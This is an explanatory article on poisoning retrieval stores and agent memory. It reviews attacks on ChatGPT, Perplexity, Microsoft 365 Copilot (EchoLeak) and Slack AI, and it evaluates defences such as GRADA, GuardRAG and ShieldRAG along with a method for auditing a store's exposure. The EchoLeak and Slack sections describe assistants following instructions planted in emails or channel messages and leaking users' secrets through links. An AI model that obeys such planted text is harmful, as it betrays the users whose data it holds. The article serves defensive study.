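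The test makes the laboratory assumption of white-box access look realistic, because anyone can look up the application's default embedding model and download it. It leaves open whether an attacker could get poisoned text into the application, since the researchers edited the novel themselves and an outsider would have to get a user to upload a tampered copy.

### Ten passages against established brands

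Ben-Tov and Sharif's other case study, the invented phone brand, simulated a product search and didn't involve a deployed system. Still, its results for real brands show how much competition the planted passages faced. The table gives the share of test questions for which each brand appeared in the top ten.

| Brand | Passages containing its keywords | Before the attack | After the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
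| Galaxy | 13,700 | 82.5% | 82.5% |
| iPhone | 114,900 | 77.5% | 75.0% |
| Pixel | 37,400 | 68.8% | 65.0% |
| OnePlus | 77 | 16.2% | 15.0% |
| Xiaomi | 212 | 7.5% | 7.5% |
| Invented brand | 10 | 0% | 76.2% |

With ten tuned passages, the invented brand became about as visible as the iPhone. The paper overstates the attack's strength by emphasizing that the iPhone was counted in more than 10,000 times as many passages. The iPhone's keywords include "Apple", so some of those passages are presumably about fruit. The tuned passages competed only with the few that answered a question about buying a phone, including some of the 200 promotional texts that the researchers had added.

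The attack barely affected the real brands, so a manufacturer that monitored only its own visibility would have noticed almost nothing. All the rates are multiples of 1/80, which suggests that there were 80 test questions and that the iPhone disappeared from the results for two of them and the Pixel for three.

### Web search that names its sources

AI search services often list the web pages used for an answer so that users can check them. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *The RAG Paradox*, point out that an attacker can use the same list to find which sites supply the answers, then publish on those that accept uploads from anyone. The attacker doesn't need access to the embedding model or to users' questions.

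Researchers tested retrieval poisoning live on ChatGPT and Perplexity, an AI search engine. The subjects were fictional people, for whom they first published supporting pages on sites such as LinkedIn and Blogger, and rare species, such as a little-known frog. They wrote five questions for each subject and checked that both services answered correctly. Then they published pages with false information and asked again.

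| Subject | Service | Poisoned page retrieved | Correct answers before | Correct answers after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fictional people | ChatGPT | 99% | 100% | 5% |
| Fictional people | Perplexity | 99% | 100% | 35% |
| Rare species | ChatGPT | 20% | 100% | 85% |
| Rare species | Perplexity | 40% | 100% | 85% |

The web is about as large as a corpus can be, but its size did not protect against false pages about the fictional people, because the only pages about them were presumably those the researchers had published. For the rare species, a few genuine pages were enough to keep the false ones out of most answers. One would expect both results if competition from other pages on the particular question matters more than corpus size.

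The prompt told both services to search for information, compare sources and explain any contradictions. The instruction to search helped the attacker, since a service that answers from memory retrieves no poisoned text, but the instruction to compare sources made the attack harder. In one case Perplexity reported that its sources disagreed about the shape of a frog's snout, which counts as a wrong answer but is less harmful than a confident falsehood. The accuracy figures are all multiples of 5%, so there may have been only about 20 questions of each kind.

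The researchers only simulated the larger attack the paper proposes, in which someone floods these sites with false documents without targeting any particular question. They picked documents at random from the HotpotQA and Natural Questions stores and had a language model write false versions that kept many of the original terms. They added these to the stores in increasing numbers.

An attacker who imitates documents does not have to guess questions, but the genuine document still competes with the imitation. With Llama 3.1 8B generating the answers, accuracy on HotpotQA fell by nearly 21% with Contriever as the retriever and by 2% to 4% with the other three retrievers, so Contriever's result is a poor guide to other retrievers. On Natural Questions, accuracy fell by about 10% with BM25 and by 2% to 5% with the others.

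The large effects seen in live systems are for obscure subjects, while the results for questions in general come from a simulation and are mostly modest. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that a larger search space or a filter for trustworthy sources would make the attack less effective.

### EchoLeak: an email that Copilot retrieved

In June 2025, the security firm Aim Labs disclosed a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions from their email, files and Teams chats. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) is the firm's account of the vulnerability.

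Only employees can use Copilot, but it searched their mailboxes along with everything else, so an outsider could add text to its corpus by emailing an employee. Ravia knew of no setting an administrator could have used to prevent the attack.

The attacker also had to predict what the recipient would ask. Ravia considered studying the target to find likely questions, but expected that a message on a single subject would be retrieved too rarely. Aim Labs instead wrote one long email with sections on subjects that staff at almost any company ask about, such as onboarding and leave. Once split into chunks, the email could supply several poisoned passages, enough to cover a broad mix of questions.

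Aim Labs did not know which embedding model Copilot used, or even whether it used a vector database. The researchers had considered a more technical way to spread the email's chunks through the embedding space, but it required a copy of the model, and choosing the chunks' subject matter was enough. In many companies, the email would presumably have competed with official documents about leave and onboarding. Ravia reports that Copilot retrieved the email for questions on various topics, but gives no success rate or list of the questions tried.

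Once Copilot retrieved the email, an instruction in it caused sensitive data from the model's context to leave the company. The user didn't have to open the email or click on anything, but the researchers had to get past several of Microsoft's safeguards.

According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, Aim Labs contacted Microsoft in January 2025 and Microsoft completed its fix in May. Reddy and Gujral, in *EchoLeak*, call the case the first "real-world" exploit of its kind, where "real-world" refers to the product rather than to a criminal attack. Ravia writes that Microsoft confirmed no customers were affected.

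### Slack AI: a message in an empty channel

Slack AI answers questions using a company's messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. In August 2024, the security firm PromptArmor showed in *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via Indirect Prompt Injection* how one member of a workspace could use Slack AI to steal another's secrets.

Slack AI searched every public channel, including those the user had never joined. An attacker could therefore plant a message by posting it in a new public channel with no other members. SC Media's *Slack patches Slack AI issue that could have allowed insider phishing* notes that the attacker had to belong to the same workspace, so write access was much narrower than in EchoLeak.

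The main demonstration relied on a predictable request. A developer had saved the key to a named service (a password for software) in a private channel and later asked Slack AI for it. The attacker's message mentioned the same key and needed no tuning to be retrieved. Slack AI found both messages and, following the attacker's instruction, produced a link that would send the key to the attacker if the developer clicked on it. In another demonstration, the predictable request was for a summary of a particular colleague's messages.

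The attacker had to guess which service the developer used. PromptArmor noticed that the search also returned other messages about keys, and suggests that an attacker might not need to name the right service. It describes demonstrations and gives no success rate over many attempts.

An attacker spreading a false answer benefits from pushing clean passages out of the top k. In the Slack case, the attacker was trying to steal a key and needed the developer's private message to stay in the top k, because the model could only leak a key that it had received. One well-placed malicious message may work better than five, since five could push the private message out.

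Slack asked for more information, then concluded on 19 August that the evidence was insufficient and that search across public channels was intended. PromptArmor went public on 20 August, the same day as Willison (2024), *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via indirect prompt injection*, and Slack announced a patch on 21 August. Slack was right that its permission filter had worked as designed, but the design let any member put text where every colleague's search could find it.

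On 14 August, the day of PromptArmor's report, Slack AI also began searching uploaded files. An outsider might then have been able to attack it through a document that an employee downloaded and shared in Slack. PromptArmor thought this would very likely work but had finished its tests before the change.

### Agent memory

Some AI agents save notes from one conversation and search them in later ones. David Kasabji, head of threat intelligence at the security company Conscia, says that a false memory can affect an unrelated conversation weeks later, whereas an injected instruction usually loses its effect when the conversation ends (quoted in O'Flaherty, 2026, *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?*).

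In 2026, the security company Forcepoint described a way to plant a false fact in an AI agent's memory, according to TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts*. An agent reads a web page about travel disruption. Hidden text on the page names a company as the official provider of emergency bookings, and the agent saves this as a fact. When the user's flight is cancelled a month later, the agent recommends that company.

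The attacker in this scenario never accesses the memory store directly, because the agent writes the notes. A new memory may hold fewer notes than the agent retrieves, so the planted note has almost no competition. Even among several hundred notes, it may be the only one about emergency travel.

An agent that summarises what it reads may drop a tuned anchor before saving the note, because the anchor is an odd string of words. A plain false statement would be more likely to survive, and in a nearly empty memory it may not need an anchor.

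Measured results come mainly from MINJA, an attack presented at a research conference in 2025. The attacker only sends the agent ordinary-looking queries. TechRadar reports that, across three models, these queries put a poisoned record into the agent's memory in more than 95% of attempts and that the attack succeeded in more than 70%. Such an attacker can harm other people only if the agent keeps one memory for all its users, which a personal assistant normally shouldn't do.

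According to a January 2026 paper on agents that handle health records, MINJA's figures come from idealised conditions, and researchers have done little work on such attacks in realistic deployments. Success still depends on guessing the queries, as the failed attack in the *MEMSAD* test showed. TechRadar reports that researchers have demonstrated memory poisoning against products including ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Microsoft 365 Copilot, but gives no success rates.

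### How four kinds of store compare

The table roughly compares common stores, based on these cases and the experiments. Its ratings are judgements rather than measurements, and may not fit a particular store.

| Store | Who can add text | Predictability of questions | Competing content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company wiki | Employees, and outsiders whose files an employee uploads | High for routine staff matters, low for internal projects unless the attacker is an insider | Often one page per subject |
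| Customer-support store | Support staff, and customers if the store includes their tickets | High, because many customers ask the same things | Strong on standard questions, weak on new products and faults |
| Personal mailbox | Anyone who knows the address | Moderate: common office subjects, plus whatever the sender knows about the recipient | Uneven: long threads on some subjects, nothing on others |
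| Open-web search | Anyone who can publish a page that the search engine picks up | High for popular subjects | Very strong on popular subjects, very weak on obscure ones |

On the open web and in customer support, the questions that are easiest to guess tend to already have the most good answers in the corpus. An attacker has to choose between a popular question with strong competition and an obscure one that few people ask. News can temporarily remove this tradeoff, as when a company recalls a product and thousands of customers may ask about it before anyone has written much.

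An outsider can guess that employees will search a company wiki for the parental leave policy, and perhaps only one page covers it. Outsiders can't write to the wiki, which protects it, but that protection weakens if the same search also covers email. In EchoLeak, a stranger's email could compete with the company's own pages on questions those pages should answer.

A customer-support store's exposure to poisoning depends heavily on what the operator indexes. Ben-Tov and Sharif include customer-service records among the untrusted sources that retrieval systems use. A store limited to articles written by staff is much harder for an outsider to poison than one that also indexes past tickets, because anyone can add text by filing a complaint.

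### How often it happens

No public dataset appears to measure how often attackers try to poison retrieval stores, or how often they succeed. The closest is the set of incident records behind OWASP's 2026 list of the ten main risks for applications built on language models. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) reports that the project gathered 7,714 records, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. The records counted for a quarter of the ranking and a vote among practitioners for the rest.

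Vector and embedding weaknesses ranked ninth, down from eighth in 2025, with no change in scope. According to Respan (2026), a company that sells security testing, the entry covers agent memory and stored answers as well as RAG. It also covers problems unrelated to poisoning, such as reconstructing a text from its embedding or showing one customer another's documents. Some retrieval poisoning belongs under two other entries, "prompt injection" and "data and model poisoning". Neither company's summary gives a count for the vector entry, and even an exact count would not give the number of poisoning attacks.

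The records also mix flaws with harms. Steve Wilson, who co-chairs the OWASP project, told ReversingLabs that they came from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms caused by AI. A flaw listed in a vulnerability database may have led to no attacks or to thousands. For example, OECD's *Slack AI Vulnerability Exposes Private Channel Data* (2024), an entry in a separate public incident monitor, describes what the Slack flaw could have led to and notes that Slack fixed it. A simple tally would count this entry as an incident even though no one lost data.

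Practitioners voted prompt injection first, although it would have dropped out of the top ten based on incident records alone. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* quotes OWASP's explanation that "teams fight injection hard", so fewer successful attacks reach public databases. That is plausible, but the count would also be low if attackers rarely tried or victims rarely noticed.

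Victims may well not notice an attack. In PromptArmor's main demonstration, Slack AI's answer cited only the developer's own message, and the attacker's message did not appear on the first page of search results. A false answer from a poisoned store can also look just like an ordinary model error. Some poisoning cases could therefore have been filed under misinformation, which ranked near the top by number of incidents and near the bottom in the vote.

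## Tests of defences and of a store's own exposure

An operator can defend a store in four ways: restrict who may write to it, make its clean passages compete more strongly, reject text that looks unusually like a question, and limit how far one passage can sway the answer. In trials, nearly every defence that stopped poison also had drawbacks, such as fewer correct answers, the loss of genuine documents or longer running time. Attack success rate (ASR) does not show these drawbacks, because a store that returns nothing useful also has a low ASR.

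### Who may write

An outsider who can't add text to the store can't poison it, so the easiest defence may be to close a route by which text gets in. Operators often don't know all the routes. Besides human editors, a store may take in text from a wiki sync, a chat archive or a script set up years ago. The ChromaDB demonstration's recommendations include mapping every such route, according to daily.dev's summary.

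A store that has to accept outside text can rank it lower. *Utility Under Attack* (Karunanidhi, 2026) tested this on Aegis, Karunanidhi's own open-source memory system for AI agents. For each of 120 questions, the attack added three plain false statements worded much like the question. These statements made up 1.2% of the store and cut the share of correct answers from 85% to 30%.

Aegis also screens text before storing it. In a separate test, the screen caught 83% of injected instructions but none of the 360 false statements. A false statement that contains no command looks just like a true one, so a better screen of the same kind would probably still miss them.

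Ranking by source had no effect at its default setting, because a trusted source could make up for a similarity gap of at most 0.175 and the false statements had gained 0.32 in similarity from their wording. Karunanidhi then raised the weight given to the source. In a store where most outside text was harmless, this raised correct answers from 32% to 70%. In another store, where the true answers had also come from untrusted sources, only 4% of answers were correct.

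The higher weight lowered the score of any untrusted memory by 0.245, while similarity could add at most 0.45. An untrusted memory therefore needed a similarity about 0.54 higher than a trusted one to match its score, which in practice kept it from being retrieved. A customer-support store whose only record of a new fault is in customers' tickets would then fail to retrieve that record.

Karunanidhi suggests reserving places in the results instead of adjusting scores, but hasn't built this. A limit of one untrusted passage in five would still allow one poisoned passage, and in Zou and colleagues' tests that was enough to change the answer about half the time.

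### How strongly clean content competes

Adding correct texts to the store weakened most attacks in the benchmark described earlier. It is also the only defence that improves the store for ordinary users. The other methods at this stage rearrange the texts already there.

Reordering results for variety left exposure unchanged in Sung and colleagues' hybrid search. A more effective method gives passages credit for resembling one another. Zheng, Gema and colleagues (2025), in *GRADA*, fetch ten passages and link each pair with a weight:

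weight = similarity to each other − 0.4 × (sum of their similarities to the question)

The system sets negative link weights to zero. The passages then pass score along the links, as web pages do in Google's PageRank, and the system keeps the five with the highest scores. In the paper, genuine passages had an average similarity of 0.82 to each other and 0.35 to poisoned ones. If a genuine passage has a similarity of 0.6 to the question and a poisoned one 0.9, the link between two genuine passages has a weight of 0.82 − 0.4 × (0.6 + 0.6) = 0.34. The link between a genuine passage and the poisoned one comes to 0.35 − 0.4 × (0.6 + 0.9) = −0.25, which is set to zero, so the poisoned passage receives no score from the genuine one.

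The table shows results for GPT-3.5 with one black-box PoisonedRAG passage per question. The last two columns give exact-match accuracy in an unpoisoned store.

| Dataset | ASR, no defence | ASR, GRADA | Accuracy, no defence | Accuracy, GRADA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 55.7% | 3.0% | 58.6% | 62.0% |
| MS MARCO | 46.5% | 8.5% | 76.0% | 75.3% |
| HotpotQA | 59.0% | 10.0% | 64.3% | 50.0% |

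The method adds only about 0.05 seconds per question, but it lowered accuracy on HotpotQA by 14 points. HotpotQA questions need facts from several documents on different subjects, and those documents are unlikely to resemble each other. A version that links passages by embedding similarity alone, without the penalty for resembling the question, kept HotpotQA accuracy at 64% but left ASR at 49%. The same weakness could affect a company store in which only one page answers the question, because that page would be as isolated as a planted one.

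Zheng and colleagues also tried two ordinary rerankers, which lowered the attack success rate on Natural Questions only to 47% and 52%. Yang and colleagues' specially trained rerankers more than halved the rate for the same kind of attack, so an operator who installs an off-the-shelf reranker will probably get a smaller reduction, closer to the one Zheng and colleagues found.

### Whether unusually query-like text gets in

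Since copying the question is the easiest way to get a passage retrieved, an operator might reject passages that contain too many of the question's words. Sung and colleagues tested this rule with rare words weighted more heavily. At a threshold of 95% of the weighted words, it removed every passage that copied the whole question. They point out that this proves little, because the rule was matched to the attack. The table shows the results when the attacker knew only four of the question's words, and the rule's effect on ranking in a clean store (nDCG@10, where 1 is best).

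| Collection | Reject passages with at least | Exposure, four words known | Clean nDCG@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciFact | No rule | 94.0% | 0.465 |
| SciFact | 95% of the words | 78.0% | 0.440 |
| SciFact | 40% of the words | 5.3% | 0.082 |
| NFCorpus | No rule | 90.1% | 0.267 |
| NFCorpus | 95% of the words | 22.3% | 0.134 |
| NFCorpus | 40% of the words | 0.3% | 0.065 |

The stricter threshold nearly stopped the attack but left the search almost useless. On NFCorpus, even the lenient threshold halved the ranking score, leaving it below the 0.160 measured under attack with five planted passages per question. NFCorpus questions average two or three usable words, so a good answer often contains all of them. Such a rule might suit a store whose users type long questions, but it would be a bad idea where they type two keywords.

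In *Defending Against Knowledge Poisoning Attacks During Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Edemacu, Shashidhar and colleagues (2025) describe a filter for passages dense in words from both the question and its answer. A small language model first answers the question using each passage alone. The filter then counts how often words similar to those in the question or the model's answer occur in the passage, divides that count by the number of different words in the passage, and discards the passage if the result is 0.2 or more.

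On HotpotQA with GPT-3.5, this defence cut ASR from 94% to 8.2%, nearly the same as the 8.0% rate at which the model gave the attacker's answer without any poison. Accuracy was 88%, compared with 91% in the clean store. Accuracy fell more in other tests, from 83% to 76% on Natural Questions, and from 67% to 54% on HotpotQA when LLaMA-3 wrote the answers. A second version, which feeds several such measures to a trained classifier, lost less accuracy in most cases.

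The results depend heavily on the threshold. On MS MARCO with GPT-4, a threshold of 0.1 gave an ASR of 5% and an accuracy of 62%, 0.2 gave 9% and 84%, and 0.5 gave 54% and 28%. An operator would have to choose the threshold without knowing what the poisoned text looks like.

The test was also easy to pass. Edemacu and colleagues arranged for each search to return two poisoned and two clean passages, then kept two of the four, so a perfect filter always left enough clean text. They tested only one attack, PoisonedRAG, whose passages are full of the words the filter counts.

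Other filters look for groups of related documents. In the ChromaDB demonstration, aminerj checked the embeddings of new documents before storing them. The three fabricated documents arrived together, had similar embeddings and referred to each other. This check alone cut the attack's success rate from 95% to 20%, while cleaning the text on arrival had no effect. All five defences together cut the rate to 10%, which aminerj suggests is a lower bound because the test conditions were favourable.

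One reader objected that comparing every new chunk with every stored one would be slow, and that genuine documents often overlap too. The first objection seems weak, since a vector database already searches for the nearest stored vectors for every question. The second is more serious, because a store of five genuine documents is too small to measure how often the check would delay a batch of legitimate files, such as four regional versions of the same policy.

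*GuardRAG* (Jiao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea after retrieval. The system fetches ten passages, drops near-duplicates, sorts the rest into clusters and deletes the cluster with the highest combined score for size, tightness and closeness to the question. With five poisoned passages per question, ASR averaged over six language models ranged from 0.8% to 16%, depending on the attack and the dataset. The system also deleted up to 10% of the clean passages.

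Jiao and colleagues' defence only deletes clusters of at least three passages, so it offers no protection against a single persuasive one. GRADA has the opposite limitation. Zheng and colleagues tested it with one poisoned passage and warn that it assumes poisoned passages are in the minority. GRADA treats agreement between passages as a sign of good evidence, whereas Jiao and colleagues' defence treats a tight group as a sign of attack. How well either defence works therefore depends on how many passages the attacker plants, which the operator has to guess in advance.

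Attackers who adapt their text also recover part of their success against filters that look for garbled writing or unusually long vectors.

### How far one passage can sway the answer

The simplest defence at this point is a sterner prompt, and it did little. Aminerj's reduced the attack's success from 95% to 85%.

Another defence has the model answer from each passage separately and then combines the keywords of those answers, so one poisoned passage directly affects only one answer. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, this cut ASR on Natural Questions from 56% to 2%. It also lowered accuracy in a clean store from 59% to 48% and added more than 11 seconds per question.

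Wei and colleagues tested a defence of this type, RobustRAG, under heavier poisoning. They planted five passages per question, drawn at random from three attacks, and had Llama 3.1 8B answer from the top five results. They compared RobustRAG with three other defences and with their own, ShieldRAG. The table gives the results on 100 Natural Questions queries.

| Defence | How it works | ASR | Accuracy, poisoned | Accuracy, clean | Running time |
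|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 64% | 30% | 79% | 1× |
| RobustRAG | Combines separate answers | 58% | 29% | 56% | 3.4× |
| InstructRAG | Model explains which passages support the answer | 50% | 9% | 26% | 2.0× |
| Astute RAG | Weighs passages against the model's own knowledge | 20% | 64% | 80% | 1.6× |
| TrustRAG | Removes tight clusters, then does the same | 13% | 68% | 76% | 2.0× |
| ShieldRAG | Searches again for each candidate answer | 5% | 77% | 87% | 4.9× |

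Combining answers from different passages helps little once most of the passages are poisoned. This doesn't fully explain RobustRAG's weak results, because even with a single poisoned passage it lowered the attack success rate only from 22% to 15%, a much smaller benefit than Zheng and colleagues found.

ShieldRAG first drops passages that share too few or suspiciously many words with the question. The model answers the question from each remaining passage, and the system then searches for more evidence on each answer, excluding the passages that produced them. The model discards unsupported claims and weighs the rest against its own knowledge. The process takes an average of nine model calls per question. On HotpotQA, an attacker who knew the filter's thresholds raised the attack success rate from 20% to 27%.

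Under heavy poisoning, an operator could have done about as well by switching retrieval off as by using ShieldRAG. In the same paper, Llama 3.1 8B answered 81% of the Natural Questions queries correctly with no documents, compared with 77% for ShieldRAG under attack. The figures were 56% and 57% on HotpotQA, and 82% and 80% on MS MARCO.

The three best defences in the table rely on what the model learned in training, and the model could answer most of the test questions without retrieval. Removing the step that writes out this knowledge raised ShieldRAG's ASR on Natural Questions from 5% to 14%. No model has learned a company's parental leave policy in training, so these defences may protect a private store much less than one that holds public facts. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that ShieldRAG also needs enough clean evidence in the store to check against.

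### Measuring exposure without an attack

All these trials used public datasets, and an operator's own store will differ from them most in how well it covers each question. The operator can measure that directly, without writing any poison:

1. List the questions that matter. The search logs show the common ones. Add rare ones for which a wrong answer would be expensive or dangerous.
2. Run each question through the live search with an ordinary user's permissions, and record the score of the k-th result. If the results are clean, this is the competition level.
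3. Read the top k and count the passages that independently give the correct answer. Copies of a page raise the k-th score, but they count once here because they give the model no extra evidence.
4. Note who can write to each source that the search covers, including sources that have nothing to do with the question.
5. Rank the questions, putting those with the widest write access first, then the lowest k-th score, then the fewest correct passages.

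With fifty questions and k = 5, the operator has to read 250 passages, which may take a day. If the system uses a reranker, its k-th score is worth recording too, because a poisoned passage has to exceed both scores. If a hybrid search merges two lists by rank, the operator should record the k-th score in each list.

In an invented example, a company assistant uses k = 5. In its embedding model, unrelated passages score about 0.20 against a typical question and passages known to answer it score about 0.80.

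| Question | Asked per month | Fifth-best score | Correct passages | Who can write |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How long is parental leave? | 300 | 0.47 | 1 | Staff, and anyone who emails them |
| How do I reset my password? | 900 | 0.80 | 4 | Staff, and customers through tickets |
| What does fault E41 on the new printer mean? | 40 | 0.44 | 0 | Six support editors |

The parental leave question ranks first because outsiders can write to a source that the search covers, four of the five results are off topic, and only one correct passage would contradict a false one. The password question ranks second. Its clean passages are much harder to outrank, but text that copies a question can score above 0.80 in some models, and a false answer would reach three times as many requests.

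The printer question comes last, although it has the lowest score and no correct answer in the store. Only six people could poison it. If the company started to index customers' tickets in the same search, it would move to the top of the list. (It needs an article anyway, because the assistant can't answer it now.)

The same numbers can be used to estimate what a repair would achieve. If the company takes email out of the search for staff policies, outsiders can no longer plant passages there, but the fifth-best score stays at 0.47. Suppose the company also publishes four more passages on parental leave, for example in the payroll guide and the managers' handbook, and they score between 0.75 and 0.79. The fifth-best score then rises to 0.75, and a planted passage would appear alongside up to four correct ones instead of one.

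An operator can use this ranking to decide where to start, but not to estimate the probability of an attack. Tuned anchors have exceeded scores well above 0.75 in published tests. A question's score also depends on its wording, so each important question is worth running in several phrasings.

The scores mean nothing outside the embedding model that produced them. By Gupta's SciFact averages for random strings and for the best relevant passages, a fifth-best score of 0.75 would be barely above gibberish in E5 but close to a real answer in BGE-base. To compare them, an operator can place each score on a scale from unrelated text to a known answer:

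position = (k-th score − unrelated score) / (known-answer score − unrelated score)

For a score of 0.75, this gives (0.75 − 0.742) / (0.838 − 0.742), or 8%, in E5 and 77% in BGE-base. In the company example, the parental leave question is at 45%, the password question at 100% and the printer question at 40%. These percentages are only a rough guide across models, because attackers can push text further in some embedding spaces than in others. An operator who changes the embedding model should run the whole list again, because the old scores and any cut-off based on them will not apply to the new one.
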